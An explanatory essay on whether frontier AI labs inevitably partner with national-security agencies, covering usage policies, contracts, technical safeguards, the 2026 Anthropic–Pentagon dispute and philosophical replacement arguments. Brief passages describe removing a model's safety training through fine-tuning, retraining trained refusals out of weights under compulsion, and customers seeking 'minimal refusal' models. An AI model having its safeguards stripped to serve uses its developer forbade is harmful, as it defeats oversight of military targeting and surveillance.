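# Whether national-security partnerships are inevitable for frontier AI labs, and how government demand shapes their safety commitments

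## Usage policies, safety commitments and the government as a customer

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their national-security partnerships are agreements to supply those models to armed forces and intelligence agencies for work such as logistics, intelligence analysis and planning strikes. In the United States, the main customer is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

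For years the labs mostly avoided military work. Google withdrew from a Pentagon project in 2018 after its employees protested, and OpenAI's rules banned military use until January 2024. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed Pentagon contracts. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions on how the military could use its model, Claude. The Pentagon moved to exclude the company from defence systems as a "supply-chain risk", and OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours.

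People draw opposite lessons from this history. Some conclude that a frontier company cannot avoid working for the state, so refusing only gives the work to a competitor. Others conclude that a developer's promises hold only if it is prepared to turn a customer away. Both sides talk about a lab's "restrictions" or "red lines" without distinguishing between the different kinds.

### Three layers of restriction

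A developer can restrict a customer through its usage policy, through a clause in a contract, and through technical safeguards.

A usage policy is a developer's published rules for what customers may do with its models. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that these rules are legally binding because developers write them into their terms of service or model licences, and that a developer can punish a breach by, for example, banning the account. The developer alone writes the policy and can change it. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) lists revisions in January 2024, January 2025 and October 2025. Anyone can read the policy, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether the developer enforces it. Klyman cites transparency reports in which ten of 14 developers gave at least high-level details about enforcement. Google disclosed that it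 had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military rules. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she argues that the companies keep the wording of these policies vague on purpose, to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. This is one former insider's opinion, but the cases below give it some support.

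A contract clause applies to a single customer and can override the published policy for that customer. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may sign contracts with governments that "tailor use restrictions" to the customer's mission and legal authorities if it judges the remaining protections adequate. Changing a contract normally requires both parties to agree. However, *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the US government has powers a private customer lacks, including ordering changes to a contract and ending it for its own convenience. Usually only the parties can read the full contract, so everyone else depends on what the company chooses to post and what Freedom of Information Act lawsuits reveal.

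Technical safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that block or detect a use regardless of the contract's terms. They are the only one of the three that can stop a use while it is happening; under a contract, the developer can only complain afterwards. Who controls the safeguards depends on where the model runs. A developer can update a filter overnight if the model runs on its own servers. If the model runs on a customer's hardware, the customer can leave the filter out, and a customer who holds the model's weights (its numerical parameters) can retrain it to remove the refusals. Hosted models are also vulnerable to retraining. Klyman cites work in which researchers removed safety training through a developer's own fine-tuning service.

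### One request, followed through

Suppose an officer asks a model to rank a list of enemy positions for an airstrike.

Anthropic's usage policy, as it stood in late November 2026, appears to prohibit use for military targeting outright. It bans developing or operating software for weapons functions "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and its surveillance section bans tracking people for battlefield management.

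The contract can change that answer. A December 2025 copy of Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company might allow selected agencies to do, and stated that the ban on designing or using weapons remained. But by March 2026, according to Washington Post reporting that Tillipman cites, Claude was generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran, inside a military system run by the software company Palantir. Anthropic and the Pentagon may have regarded a proposed target as intelligence analysis, so long as a person decided whether to strike, or the contract may have allowed more than the help page did. Nobody outside can tell without the contract's text. Anthropic did state that its Pentagon contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the two limits that it and the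 Pentagon later disputed. Generating a list of targets for an officer to approve crosses neither limit.

The contract passage published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". This is a version of the "any lawful use" term, which permits any legal use regardless of the vendor's own policy. The weapons clause bars the system from *independently* directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it does not bar the system from ranking targets for a human officer.

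The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to prioritise targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The article also describes a Pentagon contract document that asked for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the executed contract contains this language. The government has redacted the corresponding passage in the version that OpenAI signed on 27 February.

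OpenAI also denies supplying models with their "guardrails off". But days earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Both statements could be true if the safeguards they lifted were mostly usage rules and the ones OpenAI kept were filters and trained refusals. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* suggests this, reporting that the terms for the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot platform did not let OpenAI impose its own view of acceptable use. The public record does not show how a military version of the model would answer the officer.

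### What the published policies have contained

The usage policy is the only layer that researchers can study systematically, and Klyman's study is the broadest attempt. Klyman gathered the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024, listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited, and marked which developers named each one. Only seven developers named weapons: the research institute AI2, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Seven policies prohibited surveillance content, and AI2's specifically mentioned "military surveillance". By comparison, 26 prohibited misinformation or disinformation.

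Klyman counted a prohibition only where the wording nearly matched, so a blank in the grid doesn't mean that a developer welcomed weapons work. All 30 policies banned illegal content, but that does little to restrain an army, because governments normally regard their own armies' operations as lawful. Klyman also noted that a developer with a weapons clause might still negotiate a custom contract with an arms manufacturer.

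*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, collected in November 2025. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms had clauses against developing weapons, and only those two had a full set of restrictions on surveillance and law enforcement. Google's had one clause on tracking people without their consent. The paper took its main categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own terms, so those two companies were likely to look the most thorough. It also covers only five companies, compared with Klyman's 30, so the two studies can't show a trend.

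By November 2025, four of the five companies held Pentagon contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI had published bans on weapons development, while Google and xAI had not. In this small group, an outsider could not tell from such a ban whether a company sold to the military.

### Limits on customers and commitments about the model

Usage limits restrict what customers may do with a model. Labs also make promises about their own conduct, including how they will test a model, how they will protect its weights from theft, and when they will hold back a release. Both are safety commitments in the broad sense, and people often fail to distinguish them.

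AI companies set out their main safety commitments in frontier safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies that have published one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more have joined since. The policies METR studied set capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or automate AI research, and require the developer to take stronger precautions when a model reaches one.

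Helping the military with targeting doesn't require a lab to skip a biological-weapons test. A lab could therefore accept every lawful military use and still keep all its testing promises, and it could break those promises even if it turned the Pentagon down.

Usage policies and safety commitments overlap in places. In the December 2025 copy, Anthropic's exceptions for governments applied only to models at "AI Safety Level 2", which on paper excluded any model the company had judged dangerous enough to need stricter protection. The refusals and filters that enforce a usage policy can also be the ones that block access to a dangerous capability, so a customer who wants fewer refusals may unintentionally weaken both.

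### How a model reaches the military

How the military gets a model largely determines whose terms apply. A lab can contract directly with the Pentagon, a cloud company can resell the model, an integrator can build it into a larger system, or the military can download the weights and run them itself.

A direct contract gives the developer the most say, though how much depends on the legal form. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a dispute procedure. Under that procedure, a contractor who objects to something the government does normally has to keep working and claim money later. Much of the reporting suggests that the AI deals are instead Other Transaction agreements, a flexible type of defence contract outside the standard rules. Anthropic's July 2025 award, worth up to $200 million, was one. Tillipman explains that the parties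 negotiate the protections in such an agreement. They can include the standard dispute procedure but do not have to. In principle, a lab with a strong bargaining position might win a right to suspend service that an ordinary contractor would never get, while a lab in a hurry might get very little protection. OpenAI did not say what type of contract it signed in February 2026, and the remedy it names in public is termination, which means withdrawing the model after a breach has happened.

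Resale through a cloud company can bypass the developer's policy. Microsoft began selling OpenAI's GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, The Intercept (2024) reported, and Wired later found that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud that year. OpenAI still banned military use at the time, but a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the government service ran under Microsoft's terms, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*.

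Anthropic's current policy formally closes this gap by covering customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, but enforcement depends on the reseller. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had built tools to enforce the differing policies of the developers whose models they carry.

When the government gets a model through an integrator, an additional contract is involved. In February 2026 Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, Axios reported, and the military had access to it through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic also had its own agreement with the Pentagon, but that agreement did not necessarily govern how Claude was used inside Palantir's product. Tillipman notes that the relevant terms may be in a private commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer, with different rights and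 leverage.

Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer has little control over their use beyond the licence. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes how Meta, whose Llama models anyone can download, exempted US military and intelligence agencies from its ban on military use. If Meta had kept the ban for these agencies, it would have had few ways to detect a breach. Klyman adds that courts might not enforce such a licence because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model, but still expects companies to comply out of legal caution.

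Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that a Pentagon drone-swarm trial was using OpenAI's downloadable models. A company spokesperson replied that the use would have to comply with OpenAI's usage policy. Shoker observes that the policy can be read as allowing or prohibiting the use, depending on whether turning an operator's speech into commands for armed drones counts as helping to build a weapon.

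A lab can also give a customer its model weights without releasing them publicly. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its own supercomputer, Venado, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*.

### Who can see inside a classified network

Classified networks are government computer systems that carry secret information and are closed to anyone without a security clearance. Some are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. The seven included Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, so the resellers now have their own agreements for classified networks.

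*When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts testimony by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, that Claude ran in an air-gapped system with no remote access and that Anthropic could not push an update without the Pentagon's knowledge and action. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that the company also told an appeals court it has no visibility into the model and no way to shut it down once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But if Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, it also cannot tell whether the military is keeping to the two limits.

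OpenAI says that for its own classified work it deploys only through the cloud, runs and updates the filters itself, and involves engineers and safety researchers with clearances. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If this is accurate, OpenAI can check on its customer in a way that Anthropic could not, even though OpenAI's contract permits more. But the public cannot inspect the filters or learn what they have blocked.

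## The argument that partnership is unavoidable and the argument for refusing

A lab that dislikes these arrangements could simply stay out of military work. People who call national-security partnerships inevitable doubt that this would achieve anything, or that a lab could keep it up. They may be making any of three claims:

- The state will obtain frontier AI from someone.
- Every frontier lab will end up supplying it.
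- Whoever supplies it must accept the state's terms.

Even if the state will always get AI from some lab, it doesn't follow that every lab will end up supplying it. The Pentagon could get all the AI it wanted from two or three companies while the others stayed out for good. Neither claim settles the terms of supply. Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon in February 2026, and their dispute was over Anthropic's two limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Even if the Pentagon can always find a model somewhere, that doesn't show that it will always find one without such limits.

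### Another supplier, and a foreign rival

According to the replacement argument, a company that refuses to supply changes nothing because another company will supply instead. Politicians have long defended arms exports this way. After Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on protesters in 2014, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the political theorist James Christensen cites Hammond's remark as an example of what he calls the "inconsequence argument".

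For frontier AI, the replacement argument holds only if another lab has a model good enough for the job, is willing to sell it, and can get it running on the same networks. That lab must also do this reasonably soon, at a similar price and with similar restrictions. If any of these conditions fails, refusing makes some difference.

The Pentagon is trying to make its AI suppliers interchangeable. In January 2026, the Secretary of Defense signed a memo ordering that military systems "must enable component replacement at commercial velocity" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*). *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes an architecture with the same purpose, in which the state can replace one vendor's model with another's and so keep control of its own decisions. The memo is good evidence that the Pentagon wants interchangeable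 suppliers. It is also some evidence that the Pentagon didn't have them in January 2026, since the order would have been unnecessary if swapping were already easy.

The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) raises a similar doubt about the slogan in the arms trade. It argues that when Washington cuts off foreign governments that buy American weapons, their decision to turn to another exporter is more complicated than the slogan implies. The parallel with AI is loose, because an air force that flies American jets depends on American spare parts for decades, and no language model makes its user that dependent on its supplier.

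A different premise is that rivalry with China creates demand. If China is going to build military AI whatever happens, no American government will agree to go without it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He was writing about superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, and thought a lead of a few months might decide a war. If he's right about that, the state will almost certainly get frontier AI from someone.

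The premise is weaker for the AI that armies use today. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, points out that defence buyers often care more about reliability than about having the newest system, and that the frontier matters most in areas such as cyberwarfare and scenario planning. The post put the American labs' lead over their Chinese competitors at about seven months in early 2026. By that estimate, a Pentagon model six months behind the best American one would still have roughly matched the best Chinese one.

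The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of a US–China arms race helps American AI firms win government patronage. Singh adds that nobody outside the labs can measure who is ahead, so the numbers come from companies that profit from them. These points don't show that the rivalry is imaginary, but they are a reason to check how much a given argument depends on the claim of a race. Competition with China might explain why the Pentagon must have a good model, but not why every lab must provide one, and it gives no obvious reason to drop a ban on the mass surveillance of Americans.

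### How far the state can compel a lab

Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). One reason was that he thought a start-up could not keep its model weights from Chinese spies without help from American intelligence agencies. He also thought that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that competing labs would race through the dangerous period, whereas a single authority might slow down.

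He did not think this required literal nationalisation. The labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, through defence contracts or a joint venture, and might merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He wrote that the government project was coming, but treated whether it would be good as a separate question. If his forecast comes true, so do all three claims about inevitability, since the leading labs would join and the government would be in charge. But the forecast depends on officials first becoming convinced that superintelligence is near. His deadline hasn't passed, so the forecast can't yet count as evidence.

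Proponents of a rival forecast, "soft nationalisation", think a Manhattan Project for AI is unlikely because an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants would be very hard to seize, legally and politically. They also think seizure is unnecessary, because the government can add controls one at a time as its security worries grow: procurement contracts, inspections, officials stationed inside the labs, security clearances for researchers, export restrictions, approval of large training runs, and board seats. They expect outright ownership to come last, if at all.

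The pressure officials applied in 2026 looks more like this than like a single grand project. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reported that Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of the president's AI task force, promised in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that don't cooperate with the government. Some months earlier, the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for steering industry towards defence needs.

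Soft nationalisation is too broad as a forecast. A government can inspect a lab or license its exports without buying anything from it, and an ordinary procurement contract leaves the company private. If all of these count as soft nationalisation, it is hard to imagine a future that would prove the forecast wrong. The argument for it is a good reason to expect more state control over the labs, but it does not show that each of them will become a defence supplier.

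Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, makes a political argument. He told a conference in March that an industry that takes people's white-collar jobs and also lets down the military will bring nationalisation on itself (Fortune, 2026). By June he was predicting full nationalisation within two years and saying that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for 50% public ownership of AI companies would soon look moderate, according to The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). Karp has an interest here, since Palantir builds the labs' models into the systems it sells to the military. But people with no such interest also want public ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argued from the left that oligarchs should not hold a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction.

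Adam Thierer replies in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. He means this as a criticism of the calls. But if people demand such control every time and governments seldom take it, new demands are also weak evidence of what will happen.

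jhallard uses a hypothetical escalation to consider what a government would have after compelling a lab. The government first obtains a copy of an existing model on its own terms, but within a quarter that model is no longer at the frontier. It then asks for the latest version and discovers that the refusals are trained into the weights. After a legal fight, it forces the lab to retrain the model without them. The lab complies slowly. A few senior alignment researchers resign, other teams reorganise around the gaps, and investors start to price in political risk. The government supports the company with loan guarantees, takes board seats in exchange, and ends up in control of a lab that has fallen behind its competitors.

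This is one person's thought experiment, written to illustrate a mechanism, and a real lab might behave differently at any step. The mechanism is believable, though, because researchers in California can move to a competitor at will, and many of the best are already rich enough not to need the job. The state can't make anyone work eighty-hour weeks, even though it can requisition computers and copy weights.

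jhallard also explains why this protection may not last. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable people breaks when the government squeezes it, whereas one run by 15 executives overseeing automated research looks much more like an ordinary defence contractor. On this view the government can get what it wants by waiting. It also follows that a lab which means to bargain over terms should do so early, while its staff are still hard to replace.

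### Whether a company may say no to an elected government

Some defenders of partnership base their case less on the state's capabilities than on its rightful authority. Aschenbrenner notes that democracies have already decided that elected governments control the armed forces, and sees no reason to make an exception for the most powerful weapon. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* makes the narrower argument that the state remains legally accountable for military action while relying more and more on private models, so it needs to be clear exactly who has the power to decide. Palantir presents supporting the state as a duty in a manifesto published in April 2026, which declares that Silicon Valley owes the United States "a moral debt", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*.

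This argument is strong against a vendor that can interfere with an operation already under way. If an officer has a lawful order and the software won't carry it out because of a rule the company wrote in private, the company has in effect vetoed the order without voters' approval. The argument is much weaker against a company that declines to sign a contract, because the government can still buy from someone else, build its own model, or ask Congress for a law. A restriction that both sides wrote into a contract falls between these two cases, but closer to the second, because the government agreed to it.

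Legitimacy also can't support a prediction on its own, because labs may not defer to elected officials even if they should.

### Influence from inside

A lab that believes another company would take its place can also argue that it should be the supplier because it would be more careful than its replacement. OpenAI appeals to something like this argument when it describes its classified work as involving its own filters and cleared engineers.

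The closest thing to a full analysis of this reasoning is Christensen's *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, which discusses British arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. Jeremy Hunt, then foreign secretary, argued that halting the sales would "surrender our influence" over how the Saudis fought. Christensen considers three possible results of stopping. A backup supplier might step in and acquire similar influence, or nobody might, in which case the Saudis would either fight on without outside restraint or have to fight less. Defenders of the sales tend to assume the Saudis would fight on unrestrained, while opponents assume they would fight less, but Christensen thinks a backup supplier is the most likely result.

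The influence argument therefore works only if Britain restrains the Saudis more than the backup supplier would have, and by enough to make up for the harm its own sales do. Christensen lists several such harms. An extra seller may push prices down, so that the buyer can afford more weapons. A country that keeps selling can't credibly ask others to stop. It also signals to a brutal regime that brutality will have few consequences. Since the Saudis went on fighting much as before, he concludes that Britain's influence did not justify the sales.

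He starts by presuming that arming the Saudi campaign was wrong, because it was hitting markets and hospitals. A model that summarises logistics reports for the US Army doesn't call for that presumption, so a lab has much less to make up for. But a lab that claims influence should still be able to point to some use that it prevented and that its likely replacement would have allowed. It will rarely be able to show this in public when the work is classified.

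The influence argument is also hard to reconcile with the replacement argument. If the Pentagon can easily swap one lab for another, it can ignore or drop a supplier that objects. Christensen recalls a British defence secretary, Michael Fallon, who urged fellow politicians to stop criticising Saudi Arabia because the criticism might lose Britain a sale of fighter planes. In that case the prospect of a sale was restraining the seller. A lab that is hard to replace has real influence, but then its refusal would matter too.

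The two arguments can be reconciled. Suppose two labs have equally good models, but one tests and filters its model more carefully. The Pentagon might not care which it gets, in which case the more careful lab would do some good without disadvantaging the customer. A lab's influence is therefore plausible where the customer is indifferent or grateful, as with reliability testing, but much less plausible where the customer wants what the lab hopes to prevent.

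### What refusing might achieve

The case for refusing begins with credibility. A published rule costs a company nothing until a customer offers good money for something the rule forbids. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether a lab would keep its rule, and vague wording of the kind Sarah Shoker describes can postpone a clear test of this indefinitely. Turning down a contract is expensive, so a lab that didn't mean its policy would be less likely to do it.

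But a refusal shows outsiders only that the company will accept a particular loss to keep a particular promise. A lab that refuses to work with the Pentagon over surveillance might still cut short its testing for biological-weapons risks when a competitor is about to release a better model. And if a refusal wins the company new customers and pleases its staff, the company lost less than it seemed to, so the refusal is weaker evidence of what it would do when keeping a promise would badly hurt it.

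Frontier labs that sell mainly to businesses and consumers can afford to lose the Pentagon's direct revenue, judging by the size of Anthropic's 2025 award. It was worth at most $200 million, while jhallard describes labs that have committed to buying billions or tens of billions of dollars of computing power. The full $200 million would be 2% of a $10 billion commitment.

A lab may, however, need the Pentagon's goodwill. Export controls, exclusion from the defence supply chain and nervous investors can all damage its commercial business, which brings in most of its money. The government can therefore strongly influence how much money a lab loses by refusing. Refusing under that threat is more convincing evidence of commitment, but it is also harder to keep up for years.

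The small number of suppliers also strengthens the case for refusing. jhallard counts three or four organisations capable of producing state-of-the-art models, so one refusal removes a large part of the market. Christensen argues that reducing the number of sellers helps even when at least one is certain to remain, because less competition tends to raise the price. He adds that suppliers often depend on one another. When Germany stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, British politicians complained that BAE Systems could no longer fulfil its contracts, because German companies helped to build the same fighter plane. Similarly, if a lab's model is part of an integrator's product, the lab's refusal could hold up the integrator's contracts as well as its own.

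Finally, a refusal can cause delay or change the terms. The new supplier has to get its model approved for secure networks and built into existing software, and users have to learn how it behaves. The delay might hold back an autonomous weapon until someone has tested it properly, or it might leave analysts without a tool that helps them avoid hitting civilians. The Pentagon might offer the next supplier better terms after losing one over a clause, or the next supplier might be so eager to win the business that it asks for less.

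### Glover's chemist

Philosophers have long discussed the replacement argument, mostly since Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Glover imagines a scientist who is offered work on chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover's other example is Britain supplying arms to apartheid South Africa. He observes that a hired killer or a concentration-camp guard could use the same excuse, since someone is always willing to do those jobs too. Most people don't take the excuse seriously in such cases, but Glover thinks it is very hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges actions by their consequences.

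He gives little weight to the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?" The philosopher David Lyons had pointed out that the answer depends on how one describes "that". The scientist is proposing that scientists may work on chemical weapons if others would otherwise take their places, not that all scientists should. If everyone followed that rule, the result would be much the same as it is now.

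Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. In an election, an extra vote for a candidate who has already won doesn't change who wins. Other harms are a matter of degree, and one person's contribution may be too small to notice. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. The villagers lose all their lunches again, although no single bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm to each villager. Kagan (2011) discusses the general puzzle of cases where enough people acting in some way produces a bad result, although no one person's act seems to matter.

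The replacement argument, that another lab will supply the Pentagon if one refuses, is strongest when the only issue is whether the Pentagon has any frontier model at all. Once one lab has supplied a model, a second lab's decision doesn't change that. But the quality of what the Pentagon has, how soon it arrives and how much it costs are matters of degree, and each lab's decision makes some difference to them.

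Glover thinks the most promising reply is to look at side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can do more useful research instead. Colleagues who respect the scientist may take notice, and the scientist can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job to do it slowly and badly will have to keep up a lie for years, and the dishonesty may spread to life outside work. Side effects can also build on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these cases "spirals" and admits that no one can predict where one will start or how fast it will go.

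He also admits that side effects may not be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do better to take the job, while a refusal from someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a lot. Frontier labs are much closer to Russell's position because there are only a few of them, the whole industry watches what they do, and they have plenty of other customers.

Some people refuse regardless of these considerations. Glover quotes Solzhenitsyn's idea that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. He admires people who live this way but doubts that the principle is right, because keeping one's own hands clean may harm other people. If a careful lab withdraws and a careless one replaces it, the people the military watches or targets bear the consequences. A company can still act on Solzhenitsyn's principle, but doing so doesn't answer the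 replacement argument.

One can also object on grounds of fairness. Glover accepts that it is unfair to stop pushing a car uphill while others strain at it, but sees nothing unfair in skipping an election one's party will win anyway, since this puts no extra burden on other voters. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, replies that people who care about fairness think it matters whether or not anyone bears an extra burden. The objection has some force among AI labs even by Glover's own test, because a lab that takes a contract its competitors turned down usually puts them at a greater disadvantage and makes their refusal less effective.

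Christensen argues that a seller needs to know more than that other suppliers exist before claiming to make no difference. The seller also needs to know how much the buyer wants and when, whether the other suppliers can deliver that quantity in time, whether their governments might block the sale, and what price they charge. He adds that buyers normally choose a supplier for a reason, such as better quality or a lower price, so we should start by presuming that the sale matters. In February 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, which makes that presumption fairly strong in Anthropic's case.

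Christensen also distinguishes a seller who sells only because the sale won't make things worse from one who would sell regardless. A lab that sincerely relies on the replacement argument should be prepared to stop supplying if it learned that nobody else would, and it could say so in advance. His main objection is that selling arms to an oppressive state insults its victims, and that each additional seller adds another insult even when the quantity of weapons stays the same. This objection would not easily apply to AI, because people under surveillance seldom find out whose model was used.

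### Five labs, each likely to refuse

Glover remarks that the less certain an election is, the better the reason to vote in it. The same holds for a lab deciding whether to refuse a government's terms. Suppose, for example, that five labs have models good enough for some task, and the government insists on a term all five dislike. If each lab refuses with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. So although any given lab will probably refuse, the government finds a supplier about two times in three.

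If one of the labs makes its refusal certain, the chance that all five refuse rises by eight percentage points to 0.8⁴, or 41%. The difference is bigger for a lab deciding whether to give up a contract, because signing guarantees the government a supplier, while refusing leaves a 41% chance that it has none. In this example, the replacement argument is therefore wrong 41% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how many other labs there are and how likely each is to refuse. If each of the other four refuses with probability 0.5, the chance that they all refuse drops to 6%, and the replacement argument is nearly always right. If there are only two others, each refusing with probability 0.8, the chance that both refuse rises to 64%.

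The chance that all five labs refuse also depends on whether they decide independently. If their refusals move together perfectly, so that either all refuse or none does, the chance is 80%. Employees organising across companies, or a public agreement between the companies, might bring the labs closer to this. One lab's refusal contributes to the others' refusals only if they are following its lead, and not if, for example, all five refuse because their lawyers have read the same court ruling.

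One lab's refusal can also make the others less likely to refuse, because the contract becomes more valuable to those that remain. In the extreme case, exactly one of five labs always accepts, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each lab then refuses 80% of the time, yet the government always finds a supplier. If each lab refuses with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them refuse can therefore be anywhere from zero to 80%. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic, which fits this pattern, although the timing of a single episode could be a coincidence.

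The example counts the government as supplied whether it gets the best model or the fifth best, and whether the model arrives in a week or a year. It also ignores bargaining over terms. If each lab independently has a 0.8 chance of refusing, the chance that the government has at least two willing suppliers to play off against each other is 26%. If one lab is certain to refuse, this falls to 18%. A single willing supplier can more easily ask for its own limits, so a refusal might improve the terms even when it doesn't prevent the sale.

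A government that can punish refusal can also make it less likely. If threats lower each lab's probability of refusing from 0.8 to 0.5, the chance that all five refuse falls from 33% to 3%. A probability of 0.8 is already far too high for ordinary military work, as opposed to one especially objectionable term, given that seven companies had classified agreements with the Pentagon by May 2026. The state might also get by with a model whose weights anyone can download, in which case it would lose only the difference in quality if the labs refused.

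### What would count as evidence

The most useful cases for testing the claim that the state will always get frontier AI from someone are those in which an existing supplier leaves. If another company takes over the same tasks within a few months, using a model of similar quality, that supports the claim. A long gap would count against it, as would the military giving up the tasks or handing them to a model well behind the frontier. Labs that have never sold to the military provide very little evidence.

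The claim that every frontier lab ends up supplying national-security agencies would be false if one lab sold them nothing for several years, directly or through a cloud company or an integrator, and stayed at the frontier. A lab that stayed out and fell behind because it lost funding, chips or permits would support the claim. Anthropic is an awkward test because it wanted to supply the Pentagon and lost the work over conditions. A prediction that labs will "eventually" become suppliers also needs a date, like the one Aschenbrenner gave.

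Evidence about terms has to come from contracts and from what happens when the parties disagree. The claim that suppliers must take what the state offers would have strong support if labs with quite different published policies signed the same "any lawful use" clause, and the one lab that held out suffered penalties that the courts left in place. A signed contract with a limit stricter than the law would count against the claim if the developer also had some way to detect a breach and act on it. So would a government returning to a lab it had dropped and accepting the limit it had rejected.

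## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" requirement

The Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier labs in July 2025, about six months before it began to demand "any lawful use". The agreements give some idea of what it wanted from the labs before the dispute over terms.

### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the awards on 14 July. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could each earn up to $200 million for developing "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The Intercept obtained more detail through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the more than 400 pages released, many of them heavily redacted.

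The labs agreed to do more than supply software. Under an information-sharing provision, the Pentagon could give them test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would comment on those plans, report on how their models performed, and predict how the technology would develop. Google would also brief officials on adversaries' AI tactics and run seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined scenario.

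The contracts also scheduled "risk forecasting" sessions, in which the labs would predict the dangers of their own future models to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She thinks the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. A buyer needs to hear from the people who built a model, so her objection is strongest if the Pentagon relies on these forecasts without an independent check.

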